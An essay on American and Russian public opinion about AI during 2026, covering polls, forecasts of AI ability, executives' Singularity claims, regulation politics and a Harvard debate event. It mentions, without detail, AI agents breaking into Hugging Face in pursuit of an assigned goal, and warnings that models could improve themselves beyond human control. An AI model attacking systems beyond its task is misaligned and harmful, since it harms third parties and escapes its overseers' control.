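Quinnipiac's two polls are especially useful because they fall on either side of the summer of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported the March result, which was 11 points higher than the previous April's. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other companies admitted similar incidents, and Altman announced that the Singularity had arrived. The next result was two points lower. Views on speed hardly changed either. About two-thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in Pew's February survey. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a similar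 share from an AP-NORC poll.

These results don't prove that people ignored the news. A break-in at a software company doesn't affect most people's daily lives, which is what Quinnipiac asked about, and people who were already worried could have become more worried without changing their answer. In September Quinnipiac also asked about future AI systems, and 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that these might threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned.

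Some reports make the change look more sudden than it was. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that two fears about AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, behind government corruption and a new world war. But the survey first asked specifically about AI in 2026, so nobody knows where those fears would have ranked before.

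Many Russians also worry about AI. When Naked Science and Russian Field surveyed 1,800 Russian adults in early November, 59 percent thought fears of losing control of AI were justified. Those over 60 were the most likely to think so, at 68 percent, compared with 49 percent of those under 30. In the Annenberg survey, by contrast, young Americans were more negative about AI than older ones.

### How soon people expect it

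People can worry about AI without realising how large or how close the change might be. Asking them when AI will reach a specific level of ability is a better test of whether they realise it. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reliably do tasks that take a person eight hours. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

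A nine-year difference changes when lawmakers need to act. Someone who expects reliable eight-hour AI at the start of 2037 could wait until late 2031 to propose a law as slow as the European Union's AI Act. If the superforecasters are right, legislators needed to propose it in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out.

Experts may also be underestimating AI progress. The institute concluded from recent test results that the median expert was doing so substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives an older example, noting that AI became capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters in 2021 had expected. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is based on a 50 percent success rate, which few employers would call reliable, so it doesn't settle the institute's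 question.

Gallup's results suggest that opinions of AI's abilities change slowly. Seventy percent of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, but they still rate it worse than people at every task the survey covered in both 2023 and 2026. The largest shift was in driving, where the share who thought AI was worse fell by seven points in three years. If METR's time horizon doubled every 131 days over the same period, it grew more than 300-fold. The comparison is loose, because METR tests computer work while Gallup asked about tasks such as driving and giving medical advice, where people may have good reasons to prefer a human.

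The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that about 42 percent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". That belief would make an intelligence explosion hard to imagine. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a goal people had given them, but nobody had told them to attack another company. Some who agreed may only have meant that a person has to start the system, which is usually true.

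People also expect AI to affect others more than themselves. In the Annenberg survey, 58 percent thought AI would be bad for American jobs over the next ten years, but only 29 percent had told the same researchers in the spring that they were worried about losing their own job or hours. Among those who worked, the figure was about four in ten. The questions aren't quite comparable, since only the first specified a ten-year period, and some workers may be right that their own jobs are safe. But the gap is what we would expect if many people accepted that a large change was coming and made no plans for it.

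Experts and the public also disagree about whether the change will be good. The Next Web (2026) reports that 73 percent of AI experts, but only 23 percent of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. Pew published the same two figures in April 2025, so they are older than the article suggests. They are also weak evidence of who has recognised the scale of the change, because a worker could expect AI to be extremely capable and still think that employers would take the benefits.

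### Whether people judge AI by weaker products

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, published an essay, *Something Big Is Happening*, which drew tens of millions of views on X. He compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus and most were carrying on as usual. He thought the public underestimated AI partly because most people had tried only free versions, which he believed were more than a year behind the paid ones.

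If he was right, a person could use AI every week and still have an outdated idea of it. Many people have even less experience to judge from. About half of American adults never use chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and roughly seven in ten of those non-users don't expect to start within a year. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries above search results. Search companies have to produce these quickly and cheaply for a huge number of searches, so the summaries are a poor guide to what the best models can do in a day's work.

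A proper test of Shumer's claim would randomly assign similar people to free or paid AI products, then ask both groups what AI could do and when they expected it to do more. Surveys have mostly compared people by how often they use AI rather than by how good a model they use. In the Annenberg survey, 54 percent of non-users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. The Chapman survey found a smaller difference in the same direction.

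The Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that daily users' answers differed from those of the country as a whole by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question. Two-thirds of daily users supported a local AI data centre. But among heavy users in Annenberg's survey, only 17 percent supported new data centres in their area and 60 percent opposed them. The two surveys defined their groups differently and may have used different wording, but that hardly explains a gap of almost 50 points. Annenberg recruited its panel by random sampling, so its figure is probably more accurate.

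Even a reliable difference between users and non-users wouldn't show that using AI changes people's minds, because people who like AI are more likely to use it. Young Americans use AI more than older people do and are at least as negative about it, which contradicts the simple version of the theory. Another problem is that these surveys measure whether people like AI, and someone can dislike it because they have seen how capable it is. Shumer's explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect.

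### Four claims that it has begun

Most people still expected capable AI in the 2030s when four men who run AI companies or laboratories said the change was already happening. According to Fair Observer, Elon Musk wrote on X in January that "2026 is the year of Singularity". A similar post followed six months later, just before Altman's remark. In May, Hassabis said humanity was in the "foothills" of the Singularity.

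In July, Altman also said the Singularity had arrived. He said he had been waiting for this his whole life and expected it to be "hugely positive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Mint notes that he had previously predicted that AI would surpass people in most fields by 2030, and that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. If he still believed in the 2030 date, he was announcing a Singularity several years before he expected the smarter-than-human machines that most definitions require.

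The November statement, from Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was much less cheerful. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote, and he thought people's actions over the next year would have great consequences. According to Common Dreams, he warned that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves until people lost control of them. The outlet thought he was partly reacting to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who believed he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. No one had verified the proof, but mathematicians can check it, so Alpöge's claim is easier to settle than anything Musk, Hassabis, Altman or Wang said.

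Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of Wang's warning but pointed out that Wang hadn't offered to slow down at Meta or asked the government to step in. A reader could reasonably wonder how seriously to take a warning from someone who was still doing the work.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought nobody should take such claims seriously, because the chief executives had never defined what they meant. In The Week, he points to employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. These cases show that some companies overestimated what AI could do for them in 2026. They are weaker evidence about AI research, where companies are using newer systems for different work. Marcus also thinks that people could still switch AI off, and that greed is the main reason they don't. He is close to the believers here, since Vinge and the employees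 who signed the July statement thought competition would keep companies going.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, dismissed talk of the Singularity as "made up". Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, so he benefits from excitement about AI but could lose out if fear of it leads to regulation.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney object to the idea of machines overtaking people. They argue that intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale, because AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do. In their view, people imagine a mind at work because the systems talk like people, and the Hugging Face break-in showed bad security at OpenAI, not an emerging superintelligence. They are right that "smarter than people" is too vague to test. But an intelligence explosion doesn't require AI to be better than people at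 everything. Progress could speed up if AI became much better than people at designing AI, even if it still failed at tasks a child can do.

In Bostrom's comparison with a black hole, a falling person feels nothing special at the event horizon. This implies that ordinary life going on as usual is not evidence for or against Altman's view. But an astronaut who knew the black hole's mass could calculate when they would cross. The equivalent for AI would be a measurement that doesn't depend on how things feel, such as the time between generations of models. Bostrom sees only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, and says that working with current AI is like having a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. An AI that kept what it learned from one job to the next would remove that objection.

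| Claim | What it would need to be testable |
|---|---|
| Musk, January: 2026 is the year of the Singularity | An event that must happen by 31 December 2026 |
| Hassabis, May: humanity is in the foothills | A date or measurement that would show the climb had started, or never would |
| Altman, July: people are in the Singularity now | A share of AI research that machines do without direction, or a speed of progress, above which the term applies |
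| Wang, November: superintelligence is arriving | A list of fields in which AI must beat the best people, and a deadline |
| Marcus: no Singularity this decade | A definition that he and the believers both accept |

In a half-joking post from February 2026, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, one blogger tried to calculate a date by fitting a curve like von Foerster's to five measures of AI progress. Only one measure, the number of research papers about surprising new abilities in AI, bent towards infinity at a finite date, in 2034. The post concluded that machines were improving steadily while people were panicking at an accelerating rate. Its data can't support the claim about machines, because one of the other measures was a test score that can't go above 100 percent and another had only two data points. The claim about people may be true of researchers, but the surveys of 2026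 show nothing like it among the public.

### What people wanted, and what they voted on

Large majorities of Americans want AI companies restrained. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. In the Annenberg survey, 68 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative it offered. The institute campaigns for such rules and wrote the alternatives, but independent pollsters have found similar results.

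People are less sure about stopping AI development. The Future of Life Institute reported that nearly two-thirds supported an immediate pause in advanced AI until companies could prove it safe. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. People who prefer a slowdown may still support a pause if a poll offers nothing milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

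Most Americans don't trust those who would have to act. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, this distrust fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose 20 points to 74 percent among Democrats, so much of it probably reflects which party held the White House. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

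Opinion moved quickly on one subject, new data centres. Opposition to having them in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent in the four months between Annenberg's two surveys, and it rose in both parties. People can see a data centre from the road, and many connect it with their electricity bills. Similarly, spinners in 1768 attacked the machine in front of them. Local opposition could slow AI by making computing scarcer, even if few opponents have thought about an intelligence explosion.

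AI companies and their investors seem to have noticed the public mood before the congressional elections of 3 November. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis of spending by super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. But the article also notes that voters didn't rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. The Democrats' victory owed more to the cost of living, so the new Congress had no clear mandate on AI.

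Politicians had begun to act anyway, though mostly in nonbinding ways. In June President Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government evaluate new AI before wider release. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed, and create a new department. The New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety in October, and Fortune's photograph shows a small group of protesters outside. After Wang's warning, Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to ban superintelligence, and Representative Yassamin Ansari said Congress couldn't wait until 2027. Geoffrey Hinton had said Congress had "maybe a year". A ban would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

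### An evening at Harvard

An hour of argument may change opinion more than months of news did. On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, one of its authors, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked their own questions.

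Kestin and Soares asked the audience, both before and after, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unhindered. They could match both answers for 89 people.

| How much people had heard before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
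| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and most people didn't change their answers. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this exaggerates the effect because people chose from broad ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

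The audience was far from typical. They had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and their median answer beforehand was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who helped write the study. The second survey came straight after the event, so nobody knows whether the new opinions lasted.

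Still, newcomers changed their views most, while people who already knew the arguments changed theirs little. If this holds more widely, many people who haven't recognised the scale of the change could do so quickly once someone explained it, though they might be just as easy to persuade in the other direction. The results don't show whether the audience ended up closer to the truth, and the ten self-described experts, who were best placed to judge, didn't become more worried.

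### Whether 2026 was the alarm

Yudkowsky argued that AI has no fire alarm, meaning no signal that would make it acceptable for everyone to react at the same time. In 2026 part of this happened without an alarm, as it became acceptable to mention the danger. In 2025, a PhD student had said that anyone who raised self-improving AI risked derision. By September 2026, nearly three-quarters of Americans had told a pollster that AI might threaten human survival, and by November members of Congress were saying so too. It is unclear whether people know that their neighbours are also worried. A pollster could check by asking them to guess the survey result.

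But people disagreed about what they feared. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Others worried about jobs, privacy or electricity bills. These are all reasonable concerns, and people can hold them without expecting an intelligence explosion.

No event triggered a response that people had agreed on beforehand. The closest thing to an official threshold was California's reporting rule, and a state official said the Hugging Face intrusion fell below it. OpenAI and others changed their own practices after the summer's incidents, but the public had no plan for what to do in an emergency.

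In 2026 it became respectable to worry about AI, but there was still no clear alarm. Grace's account of how concern grows fits the surveys well, since most of the rise was gradual and not tied to any single event. Yudkowsky's fits the politics better, because experts still disputed every sign and most voters based their choice on other issues. Many of those voters may have been acting sensibly given what they believed. Someone who thinks AI won't reliably do a day's work until 2037 can support strict rules on it in 2026 and still base their vote on grocery prices.
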